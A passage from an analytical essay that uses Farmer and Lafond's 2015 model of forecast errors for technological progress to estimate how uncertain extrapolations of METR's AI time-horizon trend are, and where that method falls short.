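Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, turned such errors into a formula. Their forecast takes the latest value on a log scale and adds the average yearly change over the past m years. Each year also brings a random shock with standard deviation K, and the shocks accumulate. For a forecast τ years ahead, they contribute τK² to the variance of the error. The average of m changes has a variance of K²/m, and multiplying that average by τ adds τ²K²/m. Since K is itself an estimate from the same m changes, the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated K², is

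[(m − 1)/(m − 3)] × (τ + τ²/m).

With five yearly changes to estimate from, the typical forecast error is 1.5 times K after one year and 7.7 times K after ten. With 16 yearly changes, those errors fall to 1.1 and 4.3 times K. In this model, a bad year shifts every later value, so errors grow over time even when the analyst knows the true rate of progress. In the straight-line formula that METR's method implies, a bad year has no lasting effect.

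Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies, making 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This is probably because good years tend to follow good years, and a version of the formula that allows for this matched the results well.

Applying the method to METR's trend takes some guesswork. Faster-improving technologies have larger shocks, and Farmer and Lafond fitted two curves to that relationship. At METR's doubling time of 207 days, the curves put the shock size, K, at about 0.8 or 1.4 doublings a year. With six years of data and a forecast four years ahead, the forecast date is typically off by 1.2 to 2 years. An 80% interval is three to five years wide, compared with about two in Kwa and colleagues' forecast of when AI will reach a one-month time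 horizon. Allowing for runs of good and bad years would widen the new interval by roughly a quarter. METR's trend is faster than that of any of the 53 technologies, so these estimates also depend on extending the fitted curves beyond their data.

These records are the best statistical argument for a simple exponential. Trends did change, sometimes sharply, but not so much or so often that extrapolation became useless. Longer records also gave better forecasts, up to the 16 years that Farmer and Lafond could test properly. That favours METR's line from 2019 over the one from 2024, unless the analyst has good outside evidence that the pace has changed for a lasting reason.

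The argument has limits. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed the 13 that had not clearly improved over their whole record, so their sample probably understates the risk that progress stalls. Progress also tended to be slower than they forecast at horizons beyond 11 years. But both studies cite evidence that computing has improved faster than exponentially over long periods, so Moore's law is an approximation that holds for a few decades at most. Most of the technologies are products such as polystyrene, beer and solar panels, which don't carry out the research that makes them cheaper, so their records are little help in estimating how far the trend would bend if AI took over AI research.
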